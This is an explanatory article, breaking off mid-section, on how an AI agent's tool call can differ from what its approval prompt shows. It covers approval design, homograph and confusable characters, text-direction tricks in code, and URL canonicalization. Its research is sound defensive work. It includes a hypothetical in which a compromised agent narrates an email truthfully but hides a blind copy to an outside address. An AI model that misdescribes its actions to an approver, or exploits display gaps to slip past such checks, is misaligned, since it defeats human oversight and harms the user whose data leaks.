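# Can an AI agent phrase a harmful action so its approval prompt looks benign?

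## What is an approval prompt, and what does it promise?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act on what the model writes. The model itself only produces text, but the software finds requests to use a tool in that text and runs the tool with the owner's accounts and permissions. A chat message can therefore lead to a sent email or a deleted folder. Because mistakes made with that authority can be hard to undo, many agents show a message asking for permission before they take a consequential action. This message is an approval prompt, and whoever answers it is the approver, usually a person but now sometimes a program.

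Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests made up of a tool's name and its arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, every tool has a unique name and a schema that defines the arguments it takes. Suppose a user types "email the quarterly report to my manager". The agent finds the file, and the model produces a call to a tool such as `send_email`, with arguments for the recipient, the subject, the message, the attachment and perhaps a blind copy. The model usually also writes a sentence for the user, such as "I'll send the report to your manager now." This sentence is the narration, and it is never sent to the mail server.

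LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes how approval works in a toolkit that developers use to build agents. After the model finishes its response, software checks each tool call in it against a policy that the developer has written. If the policy lists the tool, the software saves the state of the task and pauses. The approver can allow the call with its original arguments, change the arguments, or reject the call with a comment, and the software then resumes based on that decision. If the call is to send an email, approving it sends the draft exactly as written. A 2024 LangChain tutorial printed the whole call for the approver, including the tool's name, the recipient's address and the text of the message, and asked for a yes.

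Someone who approves such a prompt relies on it to describe the pending call, and on the software to run that call and no other. The second guarantee is called binding. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) also requires that an attacker who has taken over the agent be unable to produce the approval, for instance by typing "yes" into a chat that the agent controls. Otherwise, the approval offers no protection.

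### How common approval steps are, and what people approve

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found that 15 could pause so that a person could decide whether to proceed, which they call runtime approval. Sixteen systems set advance limits on the files, tools or networks an agent could reach, and 14 had written rules for the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material, and counted a system if it shipped at least one approval mechanism. Their count therefore shows how many products offer runtime approval, but not how often users see a prompt.

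In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four used approval prompts at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, operates a remote browser and offered no way to approve or deny its actions there. Even choosing a setting called "Needs approval" did not guarantee a prompt. With it selected, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the software had marked the request as needing no approval, according to the browser log. Creating a draft is much less serious than sending a message, but a user who had chosen that setting would have expected to be asked.

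Products differ in what they ask the user to approve. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, it is most often a single command or call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks about individual shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and ChatGPT Actions asks about individual calls to outside services. Some products ask about a file change and show it as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. Devin, a software-engineering agent, asks for approval of a plan before it starts and of the finished code later. Gemini CLI and Codex, the coding agents of Google and OpenAI, can ask for broader permission, such as to work outside the sandbox, the restricted part of the computer where the agent normally runs.

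A user who approves a plan, rather than a single action such as sending one email, authorizes calls whose arguments do not exist yet. The same is true of the "always allow" button, which Wang and colleagues found to be the most common way to reduce interruptions. A user who presses it gives up the chance to review later actions of that kind.

The prompts also differ in how much they show. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Actions and Manus, a general-purpose agent, ask for permission with almost no context by default. Claude Code's default prompt shows the raw command, which a technical user can judge but most other people cannot. Diffs and plans give more information, but they come with rarer kinds of approval than the typical production prompt, which is a raw command on one line.

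Products differ in which actions need approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default edits files and runs commands inside its working folder without a prompt, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that always asks before writing outside the user's project folders, because an unnoticed write to the agent's own configuration could change what the agent must ask about.

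The approver is less and less often a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code originally asked the user by default about every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would start in a mode where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists that mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, with manual approval still available. The survey by Wang and colleagues predates this change, so its 15 systems probably involve fewer human decisions now than they did in April. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable option in Codex, where a reviewer agent receives the exact request and a compact transcript of the session.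 The transcript includes the agent's messages to the user, so the agent's narration can reach an automated approver as well.

### Two routes from one request

Once the model has produced its call to `send_email`, the request travels along two routes, and only one of them passes through the approver.

To show an action to the approver, software first composes the prompt's text, which may copy the call, copy the narration, or combine the two. A window of limited width then displays that text in some font, wraps it, and may cut it off. The approver interprets the shapes on the screen, partly based on what they expect to see. For example, someone who has just asked for an email to a manager will read the prompt as describing an email to that manager.

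The software acts on the arguments, regardless of how the prompt displays them or what the user expects. Mail software splits the recipient field into separate addresses, looks up the server responsible for each one, opens the file at the given path, and transmits the bytes. If the recipient field holds two addresses, the mail goes to both, even if the approval window only had room to show one.

The text of an approval prompt can be separate from the call it describes, even in well-made software. In LangChain, for instance, a developer can replace the description of a pending call with a fixed sentence or the output of a custom function. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks, but it doesn't prescribe a particular form of prompt. Whether the prompt matches the call therefore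 depends on each application's design.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) breaks the prompt's promise into four conditions. The first is trusted rendering, which means that software the agent cannot influence builds the display from the action itself. Second, the display must highlight the facts that matter for security, such as data leaving the machine or an irreversible deletion. Weng treats this condition as an ideal, because no software can work out the effect of every possible command. Third, the question and answer must travel over a trusted path, where the agent can neither draw on the display nor answer for the user. The fourth is binding, which means that no other action can run under the same consent. These conditions guarantee only that the prompt is accurate, and a person can still misunderstand an accurate prompt.

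A prompt that copies the call word for word can still fail to show what the call will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt shows only the script's name, and approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

### Characters, encodings and canonical forms

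Some of the gap between the routes comes from the way computers store text. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses for text, gives every character a number called its code point. Capital A, for example, is 65. An encoding is a rule for writing these numbers as bytes, the units in which computers store and send data. The most common encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, digit and common punctuation mark, and two to four bytes for other characters, such as accented letters and Chinese characters. A font turns the code points into shapes, and the reader sees only the shapes.

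The same shape on screen can be written with different code points. The letter é has its own code point, 233, but a program can also write it as a plain e, 101, followed by an accent that combines with the preceding letter, 769. The two look identical on most screens, but a program that compares bytes treats them as different strings, so a search for "résumé" written one way may miss a file whose name is written the other way.

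Other encodings can be applied on top of the first. In a web address, a space is written as a percent sign followed by its number in hexadecimal. A scheme called Base64 rewrites any data, including pictures, as a run of letters, digits and a few symbols. Neither encoding is secret, and software reverses both instantly, but a person reading an approval prompt cannot do that by eye.

Canonicalization deals with this variety by converting every equivalent spelling of a thing to one agreed form before anybody compares, displays or records it. For text, the term is normalization: Unicode defines standard procedures, one of which turns both spellings of é into the single code point. The same idea extends from characters to whole actions. Kodathala and colleagues write a tool call as $q = (\text{tool}, \text{args}, \text{ctx})$, where the context holds such things as the user, the session and the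 time. A function converts it to an effect descriptor, a canonical record of what the call will do:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Canon}(q), \qquad h = H(\mathrm{JCS}(\Delta))$$

JCS is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that puts the fields of a record in a fixed order, removes optional spaces and writes numbers in one way. Two records that differ only in whether the subject or the recipient comes first therefore become the same bytes. $H$ is SHA-256, a function that reduces those bytes to a short fingerprint. For all practical purposes, any change to an argument produces a different fingerprint, so software can store $h$ at the moment of approval and refuse to run anything that does not match it. $\Delta$ does not include the agent's narration.

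The formula has a problem in $\mathrm{Canon}$. By design, JCS leaves the text inside each field unchanged. If one call names the attachment with the first spelling of é and another call uses the second, the fingerprints differ unless $\mathrm{Canon}$ has already converted the file names. Some file systems treat the two spellings as one file and others as two, so whether $\mathrm{Canon}$ should convert them depends on the computer, and a canonical form is right only if it matches what the executing software will do.

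### Three mismatches

We can now use the routes and the idea of a canonical form to sort the ways an approver can end up agreeing to an action other than the one that runs.

The agent's description of an action may not match the call it makes. Kodathala and colleagues give a version of the email example in which an attacker controls the agent. The user asks for a report to go to the boss. The agent sends it there, adds a blind copy to an outside address, and describes everything truthfully except the copy. An approver who sees only the description has no reason to object. A model can also misreport its own call by mistake. Normalization doesn't help in either case, because it only reconciles different spellings of the same action, and the description is a separate text that can be false. Fixing this requires trusted rendering, with the agent's description left out or clearly marked as the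 agent's own.

The same action can be written in many ways. The path to the report can start from the top of the disk or from the agent's working folder, and a command can carry its real content in encoded form. An approver who would recognise the plain version may approve an unfamiliar one, and a rule that blocks one version may miss another. Normalization helps, within limits, by converting these versions to one standard form before they are checked. The checking software has to interpret the text exactly as the executing software will, and some actions have no readable standard form. Weng's standard case is a compiled program whose workings the checker cannot follow. The prompt should label such an action uninspectable, because a clean-looking summary would imply that the checker had understood it.

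Different actions can look alike in an approval prompt. Two email addresses may differ by a single letter, or by a letter from another alphabet that most fonts draw the same way, and two long file paths may differ only at the end, which the window cuts off. Normalization does little to prevent this, and mostly it shouldn't. Some Unicode procedures merge certain variants, such as the extra-wide Latin letters found in East Asian text. But the Latin a and the Cyrillic а are separate letters, and two addresses that differ only in which one they use may belong to different people. Merging them could send the report to the wrong inbox. Software can instead leave both addresses unchanged, measure how similar they are, and warn the approver.

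## Why can two different names look the same?

Letters from different alphabets can look alike but have different code points. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а look alike because their alphabets have a common ancestor. Other matches are coincidences, such as the Russian letter р, which stands for an r sound but which most fonts draw exactly like a Latin p.

This mattered little on the early web, because domain names could contain only the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. Around 2000, standards bodies began preparing to allow names in other alphabets. In 2002, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher warned in *The Homograph Attack* that this would let anyone imitate an existing name by swapping in look-alike foreign letters.

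Gabrilovich and Gontmakher started from a real hoax. In April 2000 an anonymous website copied the look of the Bloomberg news service and reported a takeover of PairGain Technologies that wasn't happening. The company's shares rose 31% and then fell sharply. The link to the story used a bare numerical address, which should have made readers suspicious, but many believed the story. With Russian letters in place of the o and the e, the address could have looked like "bloomberg.com". To show the danger was real, the two researchers legally registered a version of microsoft.com that contained two Russian letters. This kind of deception is now called a homograph attack.

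They also suggested defences: colouring foreign letters, highlighting names that mix alphabets within a word, and checking each name against a map of identical letters to find registered names it resembles. They were wary of banning such mixtures outright because they thought a ban would block names like CNNenEspañol.com, but it wouldn't, since Unicode classes ñ as a Latin letter.

The first specification for non-ASCII domain names followed in 2003. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ*, it left the domain name system unchanged, and computers still look up names in ASCII. Software uses an encoding called Punycode to convert each non-ASCII label, the part of a name between dots, to an ASCII string that begins with "xn--". In an example from Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, öbb.at becomes xn--bb-eka.at. The ASCII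 form reveals every substitution, but people can't read it. A browser that always displayed it would protect English speakers but make the web much worse for everyone who reads another script.

### Which characters and mixtures a name may contain

The main technical reference on look-alike names is the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, version 18.0.0, August 2026). It covers identifiers, which are names that must refer to exactly one thing, such as domain names, usernames or program variables, and doesn't restrict ordinary text.

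The standard lists the characters allowed in identifiers and restricts all others. The allowed characters come mostly from scripts in wide everyday use, such as Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic and Han (Chinese characters). The restricted ones include obsolete letters, technical symbols, scripts with few users, invisible characters, and variants that normalization would replace, such as Unicode's special letters for mathematics. The standard also allows a few marks other than letters and digits that particular languages need, such as the middle dot in some Catalan words.

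A name made only of allowed characters can still mix scripts. To detect this, software looks up the set of scripts $S(c)$ in which each character $c$ occurs, and takes the intersection over the whole name $X$:

$$R(X) = \bigcap_{c \in X} S(c)$$

If $R(X)$ is empty, no single script contains every character, and the name is mixed-script. A version of "circle" with three Cyrillic letters is mixed-script because the sets {Latin} and {Cyrillic} do not overlap. Normal Japanese writing combines three scripts, so the standard treats "Japanese" as an additional script that includes characters from all three.

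A check for mixed scripts doesn't catch "Circ1e", where the digit 1 replaces the l, because digits and most punctuation count as part of every script. It also misses a word written entirely in mathematical letters, which count as common to all scripts too. Only the list of restricted characters blocks that word, so software needs both tests.

The Unicode Consortium combines them in six restriction levels. Each level accepts everything the stricter ones accept.

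| Level | What a name may contain |
|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | ASCII characters |
| 2. Single Script | Allowed characters from any one script |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Also Latin combined with Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Also Latin combined with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of allowed characters, such as "Toys-Я-Us" |
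| 6. Unrestricted | Restricted characters as well |

Levels 3 and 4 don't allow a name to mix Latin with Cyrillic or Greek, because many letters in those alphabets look alike. But the levels measure only how much a name mixes scripts, so a harmless brand name like "Toys-Я-Us" is rated level 5, while an English word imitated entirely in Cyrillic letters passes at level 2.

The standard also has a profile for email addresses, which matter when an agent asks to send a report. The part before the @ must stay within a chosen restriction level, use one system of digits, and contain no characters that control text direction. The sender's display name may contain emoji and several scripts, but not direction controls that could rearrange text outside it. Right-to-left letters in the display name can still mix with the address on screen, so the Unicode Consortium suggests isolating each part when displaying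 it. Software can use the profile to refuse a registration or mark an incoming address as suspicious.

### How a skeleton exposes a look-alike

To find out whether two names resemble each other, software needs a way to compare shapes. Standard 39 provides one in the form of a large table that maps characters to prototypes, each standing for a class of similar shapes. The Cyrillic с maps to the Latin c. The ligature œ maps to two prototypes, o and e. For text that runs left to right, the procedure has four steps:

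1. Split combined characters into their parts, so that é becomes e followed by an accent.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Split combined characters again, in case the replacements introduced new ones.

The result is the name's skeleton, and two names are confusable, by the standard's definition, exactly when their skeletons are equal:

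$$X \cong Y \iff \mathrm{skeleton}(X) = \mathrm{skeleton}(Y)$$

The Unicode Consortium illustrates this with the word "scope", whose letters all have Cyrillic lookalikes. The table below shows both versions under .example, an ending reserved for documentation, where nobody can register a name.

| | Latin version | Cyrillic version |
|---|---|---|
| Name in its own script | scope.example | ѕсоре.example |
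| Code points of the first label | 115, 99, 111, 112, 101 | 1109, 1089, 1086, 1088, 1077 |
| Restriction level of the first label | ASCII-Only | Single Script |
| Skeleton of the first label | scope | scope |
| ASCII form | scope.example | xn--e1argc3h.example |

The two labels share no code points. Neither contains an accent or an invisible character, so the first two steps change nothing. In the third step, the Latin letters map to themselves and each Cyrillic letter maps to the Latin letter it looks like. The resulting skeletons are equal, even though a computer would look up two unrelated addresses.

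In right-to-left text, characters can appear in a different order from the one the computer stores. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but numbers inside them run from left to right. The standard therefore puts the characters in display order before applying the four steps. It keeps accents attached to their letters and flips symbols that have a mirror image, so a "greater than" sign displayed right to left becomes a "less than" sign.

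Whether two names are confusable can depend on the direction of the paragraph around them. In one of the standard's examples, one string is stored as a Latin A, the digit 1, a "less than" sign and a Hebrew letter, and the other as a Greek Α, the same Hebrew letter, a "greater than" sign and the digit 1. In a left-to-right paragraph, both appear as A, 1, "less than" and the Hebrew letter, and their skeletons match. In a right-to-left paragraph, they look different. Software therefore has to compare names for the direction in which it will display them.

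Unlike the fingerprint $h$ in the previous section, skeletons are designed to be the same for different names that look alike, so the Unicode Consortium warns against using them to normalize names. Skeletons are also unsuitable for display because they can mix scripts oddly. Software that stores them must recompute them whenever it adopts a new version of the table.

The table also produces false alarms. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three get the same prototype, even if nobody would confuse the first with the third. Measuring the visual difference between every pair of characters would be more accurate, but it would need better data and far more computation. Latin and Cyrillic overlap so much that flagging every word with a possible look-alike in the other script would flag many ordinary words. The standard suggests also considering context. For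 example, a Cyrillic imitation of "circle" is suspicious under .com but not under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic domain ending.

### What browsers display and registries refuse

Browsers apply these tests whenever they display an address. Chrome checks each label separately. According to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser converts the label from ASCII to its own script, then runs twelve tests and displays the ASCII form if the label fails any of them. The tests cover restricted characters, mixed digit systems and certain invisible marks, among other things. For mixed scripts, Chrome follows the Highly Restrictive level, with extra limits on which Latin letters may appear with Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

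One test covers names like the Cyrillic "scope". If every letter in a Cyrillic label looks like a Latin letter, Chrome displays the ASCII form unless the domain's ending is Cyrillic or commonly used for Cyrillic names, as .ru and .ua are. A Chrome user would therefore see xn--e1argc3h under .example, but the same label could appear in Cyrillic under .ru. The last test removes accents, computes the skeleton and compares it with those of the most popular domains. This catches "googlé.com", which the ordinary skeleton would miss because it keeps the accent.

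Chrome can also show a full-page warning when a site's name has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains or a site the user has recently engaged with. The check runs on the user's own computer. It exempts sites the user visits regularly and names on a list that comes with the browser. The warning therefore works best for look-alikes of famous or familiar sites. A domain that differs from a small supplier's only by an accent could pass every test if the user is new to the supplier's site.

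Firefox reached a similar policy after trying a different one. Until 2012, according to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, it displayed non-ASCII names only under endings whose registries had applied to Mozilla and shown that they had good rules against imitation. This worked, but names under many other endings always appeared in ASCII, and so many new endings were coming that the list of approved ones would soon be unmanageable. Firefox then added a script-mixing test at the Moderately Restrictive level. The test didn't block imitations written in a single script, which Mozilla considered the registries' responsibility. In Mozilla's *Bug 1332714*, a developer wrote that software could not detect such names and that owners of .com domains would have to find and register the look-alikes themselves.

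The current code is stricter. Debian's *nsIDNService.cpp*, a copy of the relevant file from Firefox 147, uses the script combinations of the Highly Restrictive level and lists 28 Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. If all the Cyrillic letters in a label are on the list, Firefox displays the ASCII form, unless the domain ending is Cyrillic or one of eight exceptions such as .bg, .kz and .ru. This largely answers an objection in Mozilla's *Bug 1913022* that any general fix would break every Cyrillic name under .com. Most Russian words contain at least one letter that doesn't look Latin, and the rule only affects names without one.

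Firefox has many smaller rules of this kind. It displays the Icelandic letters þ and ð only in domain names with the country endings for Iceland and the Faroe Islands, and the letter ə only in those with Azerbaijan's. It displays the Catalan middle dot only between two l's in a name that ends in .cat.

These restrictions disadvantage users of small languages. In *isLabelSafe (punycode heuristic) should allow Limited_Use scripts*, manishearth reported to Mozilla that Firefox displays Javanese-script domain names in ASCII, although an Indonesian registrar sells them. Javanese readers see this unreadable form even when no deception is possible. Standard 39 restricts scripts with few users partly because nobody has checked their characters for look-alikes as thoroughly as those of widely used scripts.

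Registries, the organisations that run endings such as .com, can refuse to create a name, while browsers can only choose how to display one that already exists. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, sets minimum rules for registries in its *Guidelines for the Implementation of Internationalized Domain Names Version 4.1* (2022). A registry must publish the characters it accepts for each language or script, and refuse names that contain any others. All characters in a label, the part of a name between dots, must come from one script, except in languages like Japanese that normally combine several. Where a registry allows mixtures, it must have a policy to limit confusion before it accepts look-alike letters from different scripts.

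The guidelines only encourage registries to add restrictions for labels written wholly in another script, such as the Cyrillic "scope", and for look-alikes within one script. ICANN notes that no list of characters can settle every case, and that registries often leave confusion between the letter l and the digit 1 to dispute procedures and trademark law.

ICANN (2024) describes the guidelines as contractually binding and found that only 754 of 219 million registrations under generic endings such as .com might break them. This is good evidence that registries have nearly eliminated forbidden mixtures, such as a Greek ο inside an English word. The count doesn't measure how many look-alikes remain, because a registry can follow every mandatory rule and still accept an imitation written in a single script. Country endings such as .ru or .de are mostly outside these contracts, so the guidelines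 are only advice for them. Domain owners also choose the labels to the left of their domain without asking the registry.

Klensin and Freytag (2025) argue in *IDNA* that no single list of characters or set of simple rules can be sufficient for every registry, because scripts keep evolving and languages that share a script use its letters differently.

A browser's protection doesn't extend to an approval prompt in a terminal or a chat window. Chrome's rules apply to the addresses that Chrome itself displays and opens. If an agent's software prints a web address as ordinary text, the approver sees the characters as the font draws them, unless the developer has added similar tests.

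### Code that reads differently from what runs

Look-alike letters also cause trouble in programs, including the shell commands and code changes that an approver reads. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Technical Standard 55, 2024) covers source code that a reviewer reads one way but a compiler, the software that translates code for the machine, processes another way. One of its examples is a short program that appears to set a whole table of numbers to zero but clears only the diagonal, because one of its two counters is named with a Cyrillic і and the line that clears the entries uses only the Latin i.

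Line breaks can mislead in a similar way. Unicode has several characters that end a line, and not every programming language recognises all of them. An editor may show a safety check on the line below a comment while the compiler treats both as one long comment, so the check never runs. Conversely, text that looks like part of a comment can run as code.

Text direction is harder to deal with. The Unicode Consortium prescribes that computers store text in logical order, and a standard algorithm arranges it for display. The algorithm works for prose, but it doesn't account for the grammar of programming languages. If a Hebrew phrase and a Hebrew variable name are near each other in a line of code, the algorithm may treat everything between them as one right-to-left passage, so that quotation marks appear in the wrong places and arguments in the wrong order. Someone can also cause this deliberately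 with invisible characters that control direction. In one example in Standard 55, an operator that shifts a number's digits to the left appears to shift them to the right.

The same trick can work on file names. Mozilla (2025) disclosed that a direction character could make Firefox's download screen on iPhones display a file's name incorrectly, so a user might save an unexpected type of file. Mozilla rated the impact as low and has fixed the flaw.

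The Unicode Consortium advises against banning the invisible characters. A ban would not stop all reordering, because ordinary Hebrew letters can reorder a line by themselves. In one of the Consortium's examples, a loop appears to run from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last, but the code names the last letter first, so the loop never runs. People who write in Hebrew or Arabic also need direction characters to make their code legible.

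Under the standard, editors and review tools should instead display code according to its structure. The software first divides each line into units that must stay whole, such as a variable name, an operator or the contents of a quoted phrase. It then lays out these units in one direction throughout the document. Hebrew or Arabic text still runs right to left inside its own unit, but it cannot change the order of the units around it. Numbers always run left to right. The reader or the software's settings should determine the overall direction, and the file's content should never affect it.

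Forcing every character to run left to right would be simpler, but it would make some text misleading. Standard 55 gives the example of an Arabic phrase that would then look like "welcome" in broken lettering, although the program would print "forbidden father".

Software that displays code should also break the line at every character that Unicode defines as a firm line break, even if the programming language ignores it, and should never silently delete an unexpected break. A mode that shows invisible characters helps too, but replacing a direction character with a written code can itself change the layout. One Arabic example means that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google, but when its direction characters are written out as codes, Google appears to be a subsidiary of YouTube. The Unicode Consortium therefore suggests that editors also offer a view of the text as it will finally appear.

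The standard's advice also covers the command language Bash and JSON, a common format for structured data such as a tool call's arguments. In one example, adding an Arabic entry to a short JSON record makes a value look like the name of a field when a program displays the record as plain text. An approver could then misread which value belongs to which argument, even though every character is on the screen.

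Microsoft's Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code already follow most of the ordering rules. For tools that don't, the standard describes a conversion that removes unnecessary direction characters from code and adds the necessary ones, so that the code reads correctly even as plain text. A project can require this conversion before anyone reviews a change.

### Fonts, single scripts and necessary invisible characters

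Whether two characters look the same depends on the font, which the person compiling a table of look-alikes cannot control. For the table in Standard 39, contributors searched many fonts for characters with shared shapes, and native speakers of several languages added more pairs. They then checked the pairs against common fonts, especially those that operating systems use for menus and windows, and dropped any pair that was always distinct at normal sizes. The table is therefore more reliable for typical screens than for unusual ones. Firefox has had to adjust for these font differences. The code in Debian's *nsIDNService.cpp* treats seven Thai characters as Latin look-alikes on every system and seven more only on Linux. It also blocks five characters on Apple computers because of a font problem.

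Tests for mixed scripts don't help when both names use the same script. A skeleton comparison catches the digit 1 and the letter l because they share a prototype. It misses an accented letter and its plain form, which have different skeletons, though a reader who doesn't know the language may overlook the accent. Unicode Consortium editors also describe a Tamil case that the table can't catch, because it maps one character at a time and the resemblance exists only in the whole sequence. Two letters that normally look quite different can each begin the word "shri", and on some very common systems the two spellings look identical.

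Software also can't delete every invisible character, because some of them change a word's meaning. Persian letters join up, and an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner keeps two neighbours apart. In the standard's example, a string of six Persian letters means "names of", but it means "a letter" if there is a non-joiner between the fourth and fifth letters. Persian readers can see the difference because the letters take different shapes.

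Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, needs the opposite character, a zero-width joiner, to write the country's name. Without it, the cluster of letters that spells "Sri" splits into a form the Unicode Consortium calls unacceptable. The space between "Sri" and "Lanka" matters less, since the name is still legible without it.

Since version 15.0, Standard 39 has restricted both joining characters by default, because in most places they have no visible effect and make it easy to create two names that look identical. Software that serves languages that use these characters may allow them between particular kinds of letters, where they normally affect the shape. This exception still allows some identical-looking names, because Tamil needs a joining character in only one case, and most of the other Tamil sequences the rule permits look the same with or without it.

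The skeleton procedure removes joining characters in its second step, which is reasonable for a comparison meant to be cautious. Removing them gives the two Persian words the same skeleton, although the words differ in appearance and meaning. A warning about the pair would be a false alarm, but displaying the text without its joining characters would show a Persian reader the wrong word.

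## How can one file, address or command be written in several ways?

Software that checks an agent's actions has to handle different spellings of the same thing, as well as look-alike names for different things. If a user has allowed an agent to write to one folder, or a company has blocked one web address, the rule works only if the software recognises every spelling of that folder or address.

### What makes a form canonical

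Let $x \sim y$ mean that the software that carries out an action treats $x$ and $y$ as the same thing. A canonical form is a function $c$ for which

$$c(c(x)) = c(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(x) = c(y) \iff x \sim y$$

The first condition, idempotence, means that converting a result again changes nothing. The second means that two spellings give the same result exactly when they are equivalent. Together, they imply that $c(x)$ is always another spelling of $x$, because $x$ and $c(x)$ have the same canonical form by the first condition and are therefore equivalent by the second.

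*Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited* (Fortnow and Grochow, 2009) gives an equivalent definition of a canonical form $c$, requiring that $x \sim c(x)$ and that equivalent inputs give equal outputs. In its simplest example, a program checks whether two lists contain the same numbers by sorting both and comparing the results. The same method works for the recipients of an email, as long as the program also removes repeated addresses.

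A function that meets only the second condition is called a complete invariant. The fingerprint $h$ from the first section is a complete invariant for practical purposes, if software computes it from a canonical record. But a person can't tell from a fingerprint what the action is, so an approval prompt needs to show the canonical form itself.

The second condition combines two requirements, and a faulty function can break either. If $c(x) = c(y)$ for things that differ, the function merges too much, and the comparison gives a false positive. If $c(x) \neq c(y)$ for things that are the same, it merges too little, and the comparison gives a false negative. Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, showed that the damage depends on what a match is for:

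| Error | If a match allows the action | If a match blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| Merges too much | A forbidden action runs | A permitted action fails |
| Merges too little | A permitted action fails | A forbidden action runs |

Treating two different things as the same can make a saved "always allow" permit too much, while treating two forms of one address as different can let a request get past a list of forbidden addresses. Suppose software ignores capitalization. On a computer where Report.txt and report.txt are separate files, permission to overwrite one then also covers the other. If the software distinguishes capitalization on a computer where both names refer to one file, a rule that protects Report.txt can miss a request to change report.txt.

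Two programs can also disagree about whether two names are the same, even if each applies its own rules consistently. In Thaler's example, a company buys accounts for its staff on an outside service and identifies each account by a web address. The company counts the text after a # sign as part of the address, but the service ignores it. An employee can therefore get an account name that is new to the company but that the service treats as a colleague's, and the company's permission to use the new name then opens the colleague's account. An approval step has the same weakness if the software that checks a call and the software that runs it use different rules.

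In an Internet draft on addresses with international characters, Masinter allows software that compares two addresses to report that they are equivalent, that they are not, or that it cannot determine which. The third result becomes important when comparing commands.

### RFC 3986's ladder of comparison

*URI Generic Syntax* (RFC 3986; Berners-Lee, 2005) defines the general syntax of web addresses. An address begins with a scheme, such as https, followed by a host, such as example.com. It can then include a path, a query that starts with a question mark, and a fragment that starts with a # sign.

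Berners-Lee describes the ways to compare two addresses as a ladder. The lowest rung compares them character by character. This is cheap and never merges different addresses, but it misses many equivalent ones. Each higher rung catches more of them at a higher cost. The standard illustrates the second rung with a pair of addresses that look quite different:

| Step | First address | Second address |
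|---|---|---|
| As written | `example://a/b/c/%7Bfoo%7D` | `eXAMPLE://a/./b/../b/%63/%7bfoo%7d` |
| Normalize letter case | unchanged | `example://a/./b/../b/%63/%7Bfoo%7D` |
| Decode unnecessary percent codes | unchanged | `example://a/./b/../b/c/%7Bfoo%7D` |
| Remove dot segments | unchanged | `example://a/b/c/%7Bfoo%7D` |

The first step changes the scheme and host to lowercase, because their case never matters, and the letters in percent codes to uppercase. It leaves the case of everything else alone. The second step decodes %63 to the letter c, because letters never need encoding. It keeps %7B and %7D because they stand for curly brackets, which do need encoding. The third step resolves path segments made of dots. One dot means "this level" and two dots mean "one level up", so going into b, out again and back into b is the same as going into b once.

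The third rung uses rules specific to one scheme. The default port for http is 80, so `http://example.com`, `http://example.com/`, `http://example.com:/` and `http://example.com:80/` are equivalent. In a mailto address, the part after the @ is a host name, and its case doesn't matter, so a program can treat Joe@Example.COM and Joe@example.com as the same recipient. But it should not assume that the case of "Joe" doesn't matter either.

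At the highest level of comparison, software learns from what happens when it visits an address. If a server redirects every request for `http://example.com/data` to `http://example.com/data/`, a search engine can treat the two addresses as equivalent from then on. An approval step can rarely use this method, because visiting the address may be the very action waiting for approval.

No method of comparing web addresses can prove that two of them lead to different things, since the owner of two domains can serve the same page from both. Berners-Lee therefore accepts some false negatives, where equivalent addresses fail to match, but strictly avoids false positives. Thaler points out that this suits rules that allow an action when addresses match, but makes web addresses awkward for rules that block an action on a match.

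Software may also stop at different rungs. The tests for *fluent-uri 0.4.1*, a programming library that follows RFC 3986, include the pair in the table, and the library gives the expected result. But it doesn't yet add the slash to `http://example.com`, so it would treat two of the four http addresses above as different. Its output and a more thorough library's are both defensible, but a program that compared the two would treat some equivalent addresses as different.

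### How browsers read and display addresses

Browsers instead follow the *URL Standard*, maintained by WHATWG, a group of browser makers. It defines one way to compare addresses rather than RFC 3986's ladder of methods. A parser splits an address into fields such as scheme, host and path, and a second procedure writes them out in a fixed format. Two addresses are equal if the written results are identical. The parser also repairs many malformed addresses that RFC 3986 doesn't allow.

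The same text can therefore mean different things under the two standards. A draft appendix to the URL Standard, which Denicola (2026) reviewed in July, lists such cases. For example, browsers read the host in `http://1.2.3` as shorthand for the numerical address 1.2.0.3, but RFC 3986 doesn't recognise this shorthand. Browsers also read `http:///path`, with its extra slash, as an address whose host is "path". They treat an encoded dot in a path like a plain dot, whereas under RFC 3986 this requires two optional steps.

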